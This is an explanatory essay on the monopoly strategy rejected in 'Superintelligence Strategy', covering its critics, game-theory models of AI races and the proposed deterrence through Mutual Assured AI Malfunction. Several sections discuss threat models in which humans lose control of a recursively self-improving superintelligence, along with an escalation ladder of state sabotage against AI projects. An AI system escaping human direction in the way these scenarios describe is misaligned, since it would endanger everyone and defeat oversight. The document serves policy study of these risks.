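# The monopoly strategy in "Superintelligence Strategy" and why its authors reject it

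## The 2025 paper and the two other strategies it rejects

The monopoly strategy is for one project, run by a single state or a group of states, to build superintelligence before anyone else and keep sole possession of it. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this plan and rejected it because the project would endanger rival states whether its builders kept control of their AI or lost it, giving rivals reason to attack. They also rejected the hands-off strategy, which would put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, and the moratorium strategy, which would halt development by voluntary agreement. They proposed a Multipolar Strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Its deterrent is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which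 any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced the paper as the joint work of Dan Hendrycks, the center's director; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, according to *Alexandr Wang*, a profile on Meta's site, and was still in the post that October, according to Witman (2026) in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, still identified Schmidt by his old Google job. Hendrycks still ran the Center for AI Safety in November 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported a change of mind that bears on the moratorium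 strategy.

The paper has a ten-page standard version and an expert version about three times as long, which Hendrycks and colleagues submitted on 7 March 2025 and revised on 14 April. Both versions start from the premise that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security". A rival state might use AI to upset the balance of power, terrorists might use it to gain the skills of an expert hacker or virologist, and humans might lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer direct or stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if governments already see AI as a means to military dominance, neither a pause among companies nor an effort to keep governments out can change that. The premise therefore counts against both alternative plans before either is examined closely.

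### How a lead could become a monopoly

The authors expect superintelligence to arrive through intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of AIs designs the next. They illustrate this with a single AI that matches a top human AI researcher and works about 100 times as fast. If its owner made 10,000 copies, they could in theory do the work of a million researchers. Research would probably not speed up in proportion, since experiments still take chips and time. The authors assume only a tenfold speedup overall, which would still fit a decade of AI progress into one year.

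At that rate, a state that begins its recursion six months before a rival will have made five years' worth of progress by the time the rival begins. Loss of control also becomes more likely, because the people in charge would have to check a decade's worth of changes in a year or leave the checking to other AIs. This assumes that the tenfold rate lasts. If improvements become harder to find with each generation, the lead shrinks towards a more ordinary size.

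A lead in AI also does not in itself give a state power over others, and Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. Subnuclear dominance is a sweeping advantage that leaves the other side's nuclear weapons usable. A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure would confer it, but the victim could still retaliate. A strategic monopoly is power so great that it overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. That balance rests on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which any nuclear first strike would provoke a nuclear response. An AI that could find every one of an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers would remove the enemy's ability to respond. Finding nearly all of them would not be enough, because a few surviving submarines can still destroy a country's largest cities.

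### The hands-off strategy

Under the hands-off strategy, the US government would require nothing of AI companies, not even tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. It would drop export controls on AI chips, so firms could sell them to anyone, including adversaries. Companies would keep publishing the weights of their advanced models, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run or alter a model. As Hendrycks and colleagues present the strategy, its reasoning is that testing rules would slow innovation and let China win, that chip controls would concentrate power and open the way to a world government, and that open release does no harm because AI helps defenders more than attackers.

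"Superintelligence Strategy" disputes the hands-off strategy's claim about defenders, arguing that AI often favours the attacker. A new pathogen can spread while scientists are still working on a vaccine, which factories must then make and clinics distribute. Operators of critical infrastructure often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years, so a tool that finds flaws helps intruders immediately but doesn't help operators until someone installs the fix. And once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. The paper's nonproliferation plan therefore reverses the hands-off demands almost point for point. The Center for AI Safety lists its measures as tracking high-end chips, guarding weights like classified intelligence, and building safeguards against misuse into the models.

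The objection's scope depends on the word "often". It seems strongest in biology, where trials and manufacturing delay defenders, and AI may shorten those steps but will not eliminate them. In software, the model that finds a flaw can frequently write the fix, and most of the delay comes from slow institutions. So the argument is a good reason to keep expert virology out of open models, but a weaker reason to keep all advanced weights closed.

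*Superintelligence Strategy* may not describe the supporters of this strategy fairly. It names and quotes none of them, and its nicknames for the strategy, "Move Fast and Break Things" and "YOLO", do not suggest a search for its best version. Someone can want open weights so that no single company or government controls the technology, and still want to keep chips from the Chinese military. The reasons given for the strategy also conflict, since a person who wants to beat China is unlikely to sell it the hardware. A real argument from this side of the debate seems narrower. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, whom Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite as a critic of moratoriums in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, warns that halting alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That argument does not call for unrestricted chip sales.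 Hendrycks and colleagues have answered the extreme position, but their objection mostly does not apply to a moderate one with light rules at home and chip controls abroad.

### The moratorium strategy

Supporters of a moratorium would stop AI development either at once or when tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as skill at hacking or at operating without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues give three reasons to think that states would not comply:

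- Militaries want the very capabilities that would trigger the halt. A test result that alarms a safety researcher, say that a model can break into foreign networks, is good news to a general.
- Verification is missing. No state could be sure that the others had stopped, so each would suspect secret work and continue its own.
- A treaty without the threat of force behind it will not hold, and some state will go on to an intelligence recursion.

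These are reasons against a voluntary halt, the only kind *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses, but campaigners have asked for more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025, seven months after the paper, the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. A prohibition can come with inspectors and penalties. The objection about military appetite still applies to it, but the objections about verification and enforcement become requirements for the treaty to meet. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself suggests ways to meet some of them. It expresses the hope that AIs could one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether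 it complies, and the threat of sabotage it proposes is a way to enforce limits on AI.

Hendrycks has since moved towards this harder kind of halt. Constantin reported that at the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make them more reliable and secure. Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked these for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He presented the pause as a matter for politicians in Washington, not as a promise among companies, so it is not quite a retraction. Still, an American law does not bind China, and the 2025 objections about rival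 militaries and verification apply to his pause too.

### Could self-interest lead states to a moratorium?

Behind the remark about militaries is a more general claim, that each state does better by racing whatever the others do. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, examine that claim with game theory. Their players are two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its superintelligence escapes control. If a state that paused wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1, so that at W = 1 the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states C, no matter who caused it. Each state's expected payoff is then

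EU = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the state's own level of safety and r its rival's, each of them 0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing. The chance of winning grows with a state's lead in capability and with the decision to race. A further quantity, σ, stands for technological uncertainty: the larger it is, the less a lead or a sprint decides the outcome.

From this the authors derive how large C must be before pausing pays. When the rival also pauses, the condition is

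C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

Here s is the 0.85 of a racer, P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures the boost from racing. A similar formula gives a higher threshold for pausing while the rival races. For two equally capable states, the formulas yield these values:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
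|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a situation Roussel and colleagues name Preemption. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other does not (Safe Harmony). Between these values, each prefers to do what it expects the other to do (Trust). Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, Subversion. A Frontrunner far ahead has little to fear and pauses readily, but the Laggard sees an opportunity and, with the top row's values of W and σ, keeps racing until C reaches about 4.2. A smaller winner's advantage and greater uncertainty both make a moratorium easier to sustain.

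So racing is not always the better choice, and the general claim is false as stated. But this may not be very reassuring, because the model's "pause" is an unusual moratorium in which one of the two pausing states still gets superintelligence, without any risk. The choice is closer to one between careful and hasty development, and a government may find careful development far more attractive than a ban under which nobody gets superintelligence.

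The result also depends on the 15 per cent figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, but governments act on the risk they believe in. If that is 1 per cent and the boost from racing is unchanged, the first threshold implies that equal states keep racing until C reaches about 38. Roussel and colleagues cite several signs that fear of losing control is rising: opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States then set up. Governments have not moved steadily in that direction. The Center for AI Safety noted that by March 2025 both countries had declined to sign the statement of a later summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris.

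Verification also remains a problem. Roussel and colleagues grant that self-interest is necessary for a moratorium but may not be sufficient. In the Trust band, the outcome depends on what each state can find out about the other. Roussel and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* as one of the proposals that might help two states in that band agree on a joint pause.

### Low, medium and high control

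Hendrycks and colleagues also sort approaches to AI in a table with columns for low, medium and high control. The high-control column contains both "Pause AI" and "AI Manhattan Project", the proposal for a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Although a pause would stop the work and a Manhattan Project would speed it up, both plans need someone to decide who may train the most powerful systems and to catch anyone training them without permission. A single laboratory could defeat a pause by cheating, or a monopoly by building superintelligence as well. Constantin reported that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected to Hendrycks on the DealBook panel that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". A state that meant to keep superintelligence to itself would have to watch the rest of the world just as closely, though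 it could use its superintelligence to do so.

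## The monopoly strategy and the case against it

"Superintelligence Strategy" takes its main example of the monopoly strategy from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. In November 2024 the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this was the top one of 32 recommendations. By AGI the commission meant systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

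Hendrycks and colleagues picture the project as a compound in the American desert, staffed by top researchers and built to gain a strategic monopoly. It would get its chips through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. The commission's recommendation mentions neither a compound nor a bid for global control. It calls for giving the executive branch multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, according to the text quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and added that the Apollo programme and the first Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry.

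The difference in form matters to the argument. A desert compound would be an obvious target, but contracts spread over several companies' data centres look much like ordinary commercial AI, so a rival would find it harder to decide which building to attack, or when. The difference in aims probably matters less, because a government that fears superintelligence will fear it whether or not the builder has spoken of global control.

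No government has publicly adopted the monopoly strategy. The closest in name is the US "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it. According to ABC News, in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), President Trump charged it with coordinating federal efforts so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". This is a mandate to keep a lead, not to build a superintelligence that nobody else may have.

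### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government project five months before the commission did, in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). His chapter *IV. The Project* draws on the history of the atomic bomb. At first most scientists thought a bomb was a remote possibility and ignored the physicist Leo Szilard's appeals for secrecy. Experimental results changed their minds, and the government then began the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to start taking superintelligence seriously in the same gradual way.

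He wants America to be first because he believes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this passage, along with one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Kuiken gave a similar answer when asked about losing control. He granted that there were risks, but said "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

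Kuiken also told Axios that the United States should expect to be surprised by how advanced China is, and should not count on its own spies to warn it. On this view, a government that waits for proof of a Chinese project may start too late. Supporters of racing often add that a large lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe before anyone else caught up. If somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever Washington does, these are serious reasons to want it to be the United States, but they are much weaker if the American project is what makes China race.

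### An international monopoly

In another version of the strategy, a group of states holds the monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together, and they compare it to the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. Under that plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan was never adopted.

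Hendrycks and colleagues set the international version aside because it has "gained less policymaker interest", and they hardly argue against it. That may justify giving the plan less space, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad. Their main argument also doesn't clearly apply to it. If China were a full partner, the project's success would not put China at anyone's mercy, so China would have less reason to attack it. An accident would still endanger everyone, though, and each partner would have to trust the others not to take the results and carry on alone. A consortium of American allies would not give China less reason to attack, since to Beijing it would look much like an American project.

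### Why rivals would attack

The first objection to a national project is that it would be hard to protect. Satellites could easily observe it, and missiles could reach it. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that introduced the paper, Hendrycks adds that many researchers at American labs have family in rival nations, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. Keeping secrets from a superpower would also take time and money that the project could otherwise spend on AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has separate chapters on weak points in hardware and software supply chains, energy, personnel and cybersecurity.

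Rivals would have a strong motive to use these weaknesses. China would have to accept whatever terms the project's builders set if they succeeded and kept control, and would be in danger along with everyone else if they lost it. It would therefore want the project stopped whichever outcome it expected. Promises of good behaviour would not help much, because a state can break them once it has superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American assurance that the technology was for peaceful purposes only.

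A rival would also have to act early, since a finished superintelligence might be able to defeat any attack. Katzke and Futerman think a rival government might choose a limited strike, by cyberattack or conventional weapons, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Such a strike could still lead to a larger war, but the rival would weigh that risk against permanently losing its security.

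Racing also makes leaders willing to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, later said he would have gone ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was no higher than three in a million. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a real chance of ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in a race for superintelligence would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

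Leaders could end up there without being reckless. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. Governments have run risks that large before. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

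### Possible outcomes of an American project

Hendrycks and colleagues draw the possible outcomes of an American project as a branching diagram. At the first branch, China either sabotages the project, which leads to escalation, or leaves it alone, in which case one of the two countries pulls ahead and begins an intelligence recursion. If humans fail to control the recursion, it ends in "omnicide", the death of everyone. If the leading country controls it and gets a superweapon from it, that country crushes the other.

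The American project could also stay under control and produce neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Even then, the result is escalation, because Beijing condemns the attempt even though the balance of power has barely changed. Only the ending in which the United States crushes China gives it what a monopolist would want.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks the diagram is too pessimistic because a successful strike does not automatically lead to escalation. The diagram also leaves out some milder outcomes, such as the winner offering the loser a settlement. It has no probabilities for its branches, and Hendrycks and colleagues say only that extreme escalation is the typical result.

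An example with invented numbers shows what the probabilities would change. Suppose that a project that escapes sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. Suppose also that, if it keeps control, it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a monopoly. Better security then lowers the chance of successful sabotage from 50 per cent to 10 per cent:

| Outcome (illustrative) | Sabotage 50% likely | Sabotage 10% likely |
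|---|---|---|
| Rivals stop the project | 50% | 10% |
| Builders lose control | 10% | 18% |
| Builders gain a monopoly | 20% | 36% |
| Builders keep control but gain no monopoly | 20% | 36% |

The monopoly figure in the last column, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Security nearly doubles the chance of a monopoly, but it raises the chance of losing control by the same factor, so a monopoly stays twice as likely as a loss of control. Only safer AI, or a better chance of turning control into a monopoly, can improve that ratio. If racing doubled the risk of losing control to 40 per cent, the well-guarded project would lose control 36 per cent of the time and gain a monopoly 27 per cent of the time.

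A supporter of racing can fairly object that the table leaves out what happens if America does not build superintelligence. If China would then build it just as carelessly, America's restraint would prevent no disaster and would give up the chance of a monopoly. The numbers are therefore a reason to reject the monopoly strategy mainly if restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely.

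### Would rivals notice and act?

All of this assumes that rivals would recognise the threat and be willing to fight over it. Mowshowitz doubts this, because risking a war over a technology that does not yet exist takes great conviction, and states have seldom attacked to prevent a danger even when doing so made strategic sense. North Korea gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and was right. Superintelligence is also much harder to define than a bomb, and leaders might prefer to pretend that nothing was happening.

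All sides must share several beliefs for the threat of sabotage to restrain anyone, he writes. Each must take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one other major power does too. Each must also expect that another state will try to stop it, and that the attempt would either succeed or lead to total war. These conditions are demanding, but the case against the monopoly strategy does not need them all. One capable rival that believes in superintelligence and acts on that belief is enough to wreck a project, even if the builders did not expect the attack. That rival might be Russia. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

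In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also question whether states would see far enough ahead to act, as does David Abecassis, another critic of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. China would reverse that judgement only if it were very confident that AI gives its owner decisive military power. If it failed to understand what was happening, the United States might gain such power unopposed.

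Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spy agencies and military hackers routinely spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. Many American security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and it would be unwise to assume that Chinese analysts do not.

This reply seems right about preparation. China will probably know a good deal about any American project and have some means of disrupting it. But the leaders who decide whether to launch an attack, unlike the agency that prepares it, would have to weigh a possible war against a threat they may only half believe in. Quiet sabotage carries less risk, so it looks much more likely than an air strike. Supporters of racing also make the threat easier to believe, because Chinese and Russian officials can read statements such as Amodei's about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet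 Union collapsed.

### Could one state get far enough ahead?

The other doubtful premise is that one state could gain a decisive lead. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improved at a manageable pace between 2022 and 2025, with China only about six months behind the United States. China could very likely steal an American model, which would let it keep up even if its own industry fell behind. A state behind in AI might also protect its nuclear forces well enough to still be able to retaliate.

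Hendrycks has cited the small gap as an argument against a Manhattan Project. In an interview with Lawfare, a national security publication, he said that a plan to race ahead no longer looked so robust: "We can't assume that one will have a substantial lead over the other." He and Khoja also maintain that an intelligence recursion could let a state leap to superintelligence and leave its rivals far behind. These positions are compatible because a lead of a few months may be too small for America to be sure of starting a recursion first, but still amount to years of progress once a recursion has begun. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same point and adds that stealing a model is a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

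If Wildeford and Delaney are right that no state will pull far ahead, rivals have less reason to attack, but the monopoly strategy also has no prospect of producing a monopoly. Their objection therefore weakens the monopoly strategy, which Hendrycks and colleagues reject, at least as much as it weakens the prediction Hendrycks and colleagues make about sabotage.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

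Three months before "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They grant the assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this, and argue that these assumptions make the race a mistake.

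According to Katzke and Futerman, America could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. The first is that China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The second is that America keeps its project secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. The third is that China holds back from attacking because it expects to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because China can keep pace if it steals the research and has more reason to use force if it can't.

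The first of these situations seems too simple. Awareness comes in degrees, and a government can believe in superintelligence enough to spend billions on it without believing enough to bomb a nuclear power. A race could then go on for years without a strike. Even then, Katzke and Futerman would have other objections. An advance sudden enough to give one state a decisive advantage would leave very little time to develop methods of control. If the superintelligence were controlled, whoever ran it would have a decisive advantage at home as well as abroad. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely, and that even a well-meaning American project might end the democracy it was supposed to defend. In preferring American democracy, Kuiken assumes that it would survive the project.

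They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual way, has those last two payoffs swapped, which would contradict their description.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine.

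That very low threshold comes from the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Roussel and colleagues varied the payoffs and found that the decision depends on trust in one of several possible situations, while in others a state races whatever it expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that the prize for racing alone is smaller than it looks, because war, loss of control or a coup could keep the state from getting it. A leader who thinks those dangers are small will still value racing alone at close to 9 points.

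Katzke and Futerman propose inspections when a lack of trust is the problem. They expect these to work because a superintelligence project would be distinct from civilian AI and the rest of the economy. That is plausible for a compound in the desert, but the commission's version is a set of contracts with companies that also sell AI to the public. An inspector would find it much harder to tell that apart from ordinary business.

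## The authors' alternative: deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that expects rivals to sabotage its bid for a monopoly has good reason not to make the bid, so the rivals may never have to act. Each state has ways to interfere and a motive to do so, because it fears both that a rival will succeed and that a rival will lose control of its AI. To prevent a monopoly, rivals need only keep delaying the state that seeks it so that it never completes an intelligence recursion.

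Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to expect such a bid to fail today. Developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI labs guard their secrets too poorly to keep out a well-resourced state. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful country could block them for months or years.

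Mutual assured destruction (MAD) relies on retaliation, but under MAIM a state acts first, once it judges that a rival's project is an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is a little awkward for a theory of deterrence, because the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 after years of threats had failed to end the programme.

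The threat of sabotage may still change how a state pursues AI, even if it does not stop the pursuit. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A government determined to advance would then have a reason to choose slower methods that keep humans involved in the research.

### A description and a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, and they propose that states maintain it deliberately. These claims need separate support. States may well be able to sabotage each other's AI projects, but it could still be unwise to preserve that situation. The standoff might also be worth creating if it does not exist yet.

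The claim about the present seems the shakier of the two, and its wording varies. The paper's executive summary describes the world as only "already approaching" a dynamic like MAD. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a *Time* op-ed that presents MAIM to general readers, uses the wording "we may soon enter a parallel deterrence dynamic", which is probably the most defensible version. Vulnerable data centres deter no one unless one government threatens sabotage and another believes the threat.

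Hendrycks and colleagues also changed what they expect threatened states to do. In the executive summary of March 2025, such states may "preventively sabotage" competing projects, but in the April revision they may "threaten to sabotage" them. An attack is the expected response in the March version, whereas in the April version it would be a sign that deterrence had failed. The Center for AI Safety included both possibilities, writing that rivals would "threaten or employ preventive sabotage".

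The revision fits a theory of deterrence better, but it is mostly a change of emphasis, because a threat deters only if someone would carry it out. It does make communication more important, because if engineers mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, the project slows down but its government receives no warning.

### The escalation ladder and the cost of protection

A state that objects to a rival's project does not have to begin with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible steps in an escalation ladder:

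1. Espionage, to learn how far the project has come.
2. Covert sabotage, which disrupts the work without an open confrontation.
3. Overt cyberattack.
4. Physical attack on data centres or other AI infrastructure.
5. Wider hostilities, which extend beyond the AI project.

The ranking helps each side judge the other's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early steps to convey rising discomfort and a willingness to go further, which gives the builder time to negotiate. If a government went straight from spying to bombing, the builder would not have that time.

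The obvious defence is to move the computers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues say an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars, and that hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage forces a state to bear the costs of protection even if nobody carries it out.

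The delay looks like a bigger obstacle than the money. A government that expected superintelligence to give it power over the world might well find several hundred billion dollars. But if an ordinary data centre took two years to build, the underground one would take six to ten, far longer than a lead of a few months. Rivals would probably also notice the digging, and would want to strike before the builders finished. The argument is weaker if one state is many years ahead or if AI progress slows, since the builder would then have time to build.

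### Keeping the standoff stable

States that can easily damage each other's projects might panic and attack too soon, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to reduce this risk. Governments should explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They should also put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer civilians. The drawback is that governments would find it easier to order an attack on a remote data centre, which is also why the threat would be more credible.

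States would also have to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from ordinary services. A government that threatened every data centre would threaten those its rival's hospitals and banks depend on, and the rival would have little to gain by giving up only the dangerous work. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at an intelligence recursion, which they distinguish from today's research, in which AI assists people. That line is reasonable, but satellite pictures of a data centre will not show which kind of work is happening inside.

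Inspections are meant to fill that gap. They could reassure a state that would otherwise attack because of a bad intelligence report. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will be slow to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. Simpler forms of MAIM need no new treaty, since states can begin with their own spies and add inspections later.

The last measure is an understanding not to fortify AI projects against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. A country with strong defences might have been tempted to strike first, and its enemy would have built more missiles to get through them. By staying vulnerable, each side showed that it did not plan to start a war.

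The same bargain would be harder to define for AI. A missile defence site has one purpose, but every data centre needs guards and network security to keep out thieves. The two governments would have to agree on how much protection is too much, and AI companies would have to accept that their own government wanted them to stay vulnerable to foreign attack.

The other two parts of the Multipolar Strategy, nonproliferation and competitiveness, address problems that sabotage cannot. Nonproliferation keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists, whom states cannot reliably deter. Hendrycks ranks security against terrorists and insiders above security against superpowers, which fits a strategy that requires superpowers to remain able to sabotage each other's projects. Competitiveness lets a state gain from AI without a monopoly, for example by making advanced chips at home in case a crisis cuts off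 supplies from Taiwan.

### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

A rational government might not hold back without a threat, even if losing control of a superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows why, using a game in which two states race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy incurs a cost I. With probability π its AI is safe, and it wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster and each state loses D, including the one that waited.

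A state will deploy when it would rather go first than let its rival go first. If the loser gets no share of the prize, Tan's conditions for the AGI race and for a nuclear standoff both fit one formula for the smallest prize that makes a state act:

V* = [I + (1 − π)X] / π

Here X is the part of the harm from failure that a state avoids by waiting. In the AGI race X is zero, because a state that waits suffers the disaster anyway, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. In the nuclear case, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A state that does not strike survives, so X is the full harm D, and the worse a nuclear war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it attacks.

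Suppose that I is 1, π is one half, D is 100 and the prize is worth 20. Deploying first then has an expected value of −41, compared with −50 for letting the rival deploy. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, yet each prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and this range widens as the disaster gets worse.

The problem gets even worse if a state believes it is more cautious than its rival. In this example, a state that believes its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 49 per cent will deploy for any prize, however small, because it thinks it is saving the world from the rival's version. Tan also expects a limited AI accident to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the rewards and penalties.

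Tan's result appears to contradict Roussel and colleagues, in whose model both states pause if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. The models differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing makes a state's own superintelligence safe, while Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a state's restraint only lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous AI. Tan's result therefore applies to a race that nobody expects to stop, and does not show that fear of disaster never restrains governments.

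Tan considers a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying AI without a safety certificate. Only the first to deploy risks losing the deposit, so this cost does not cancel out. Tan does not include sabotage, but it too would fall on the state that makes the bid, and it can take away the prize, which forfeiting a deposit cannot.

Its effect is easy to add to the example. Suppose that each state has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the other's project, and that a project stopped in this way loses its investment but causes no disaster. The smallest prize worth bidding for is then as follows:

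| Situation (illustrative) | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI race without sabotage | 2 | 2 |
| Nuclear standoff | 102 | 1,002 |
| AGI race with sabotage, rival expected to bid | 20 | 20 |
| AGI race with sabotage, rival expected to hold back | 120 | 1,020 |

The threat of sabotage makes a bid less attractive in both of the last two rows, but the size of the disaster matters only in the final one. As long as each state expects the other to keep trying, the harm from a disaster still cancels out. Once a state believes its rival will hold back, its own bid becomes the only source of danger, and fear of disaster begins to restrain it. Sabotage may therefore help mainly by convincing governments that holding back will not simply let the other side win. Even so, a leader who thought superintelligence was worth many thousands of times its cost would bid in every row.

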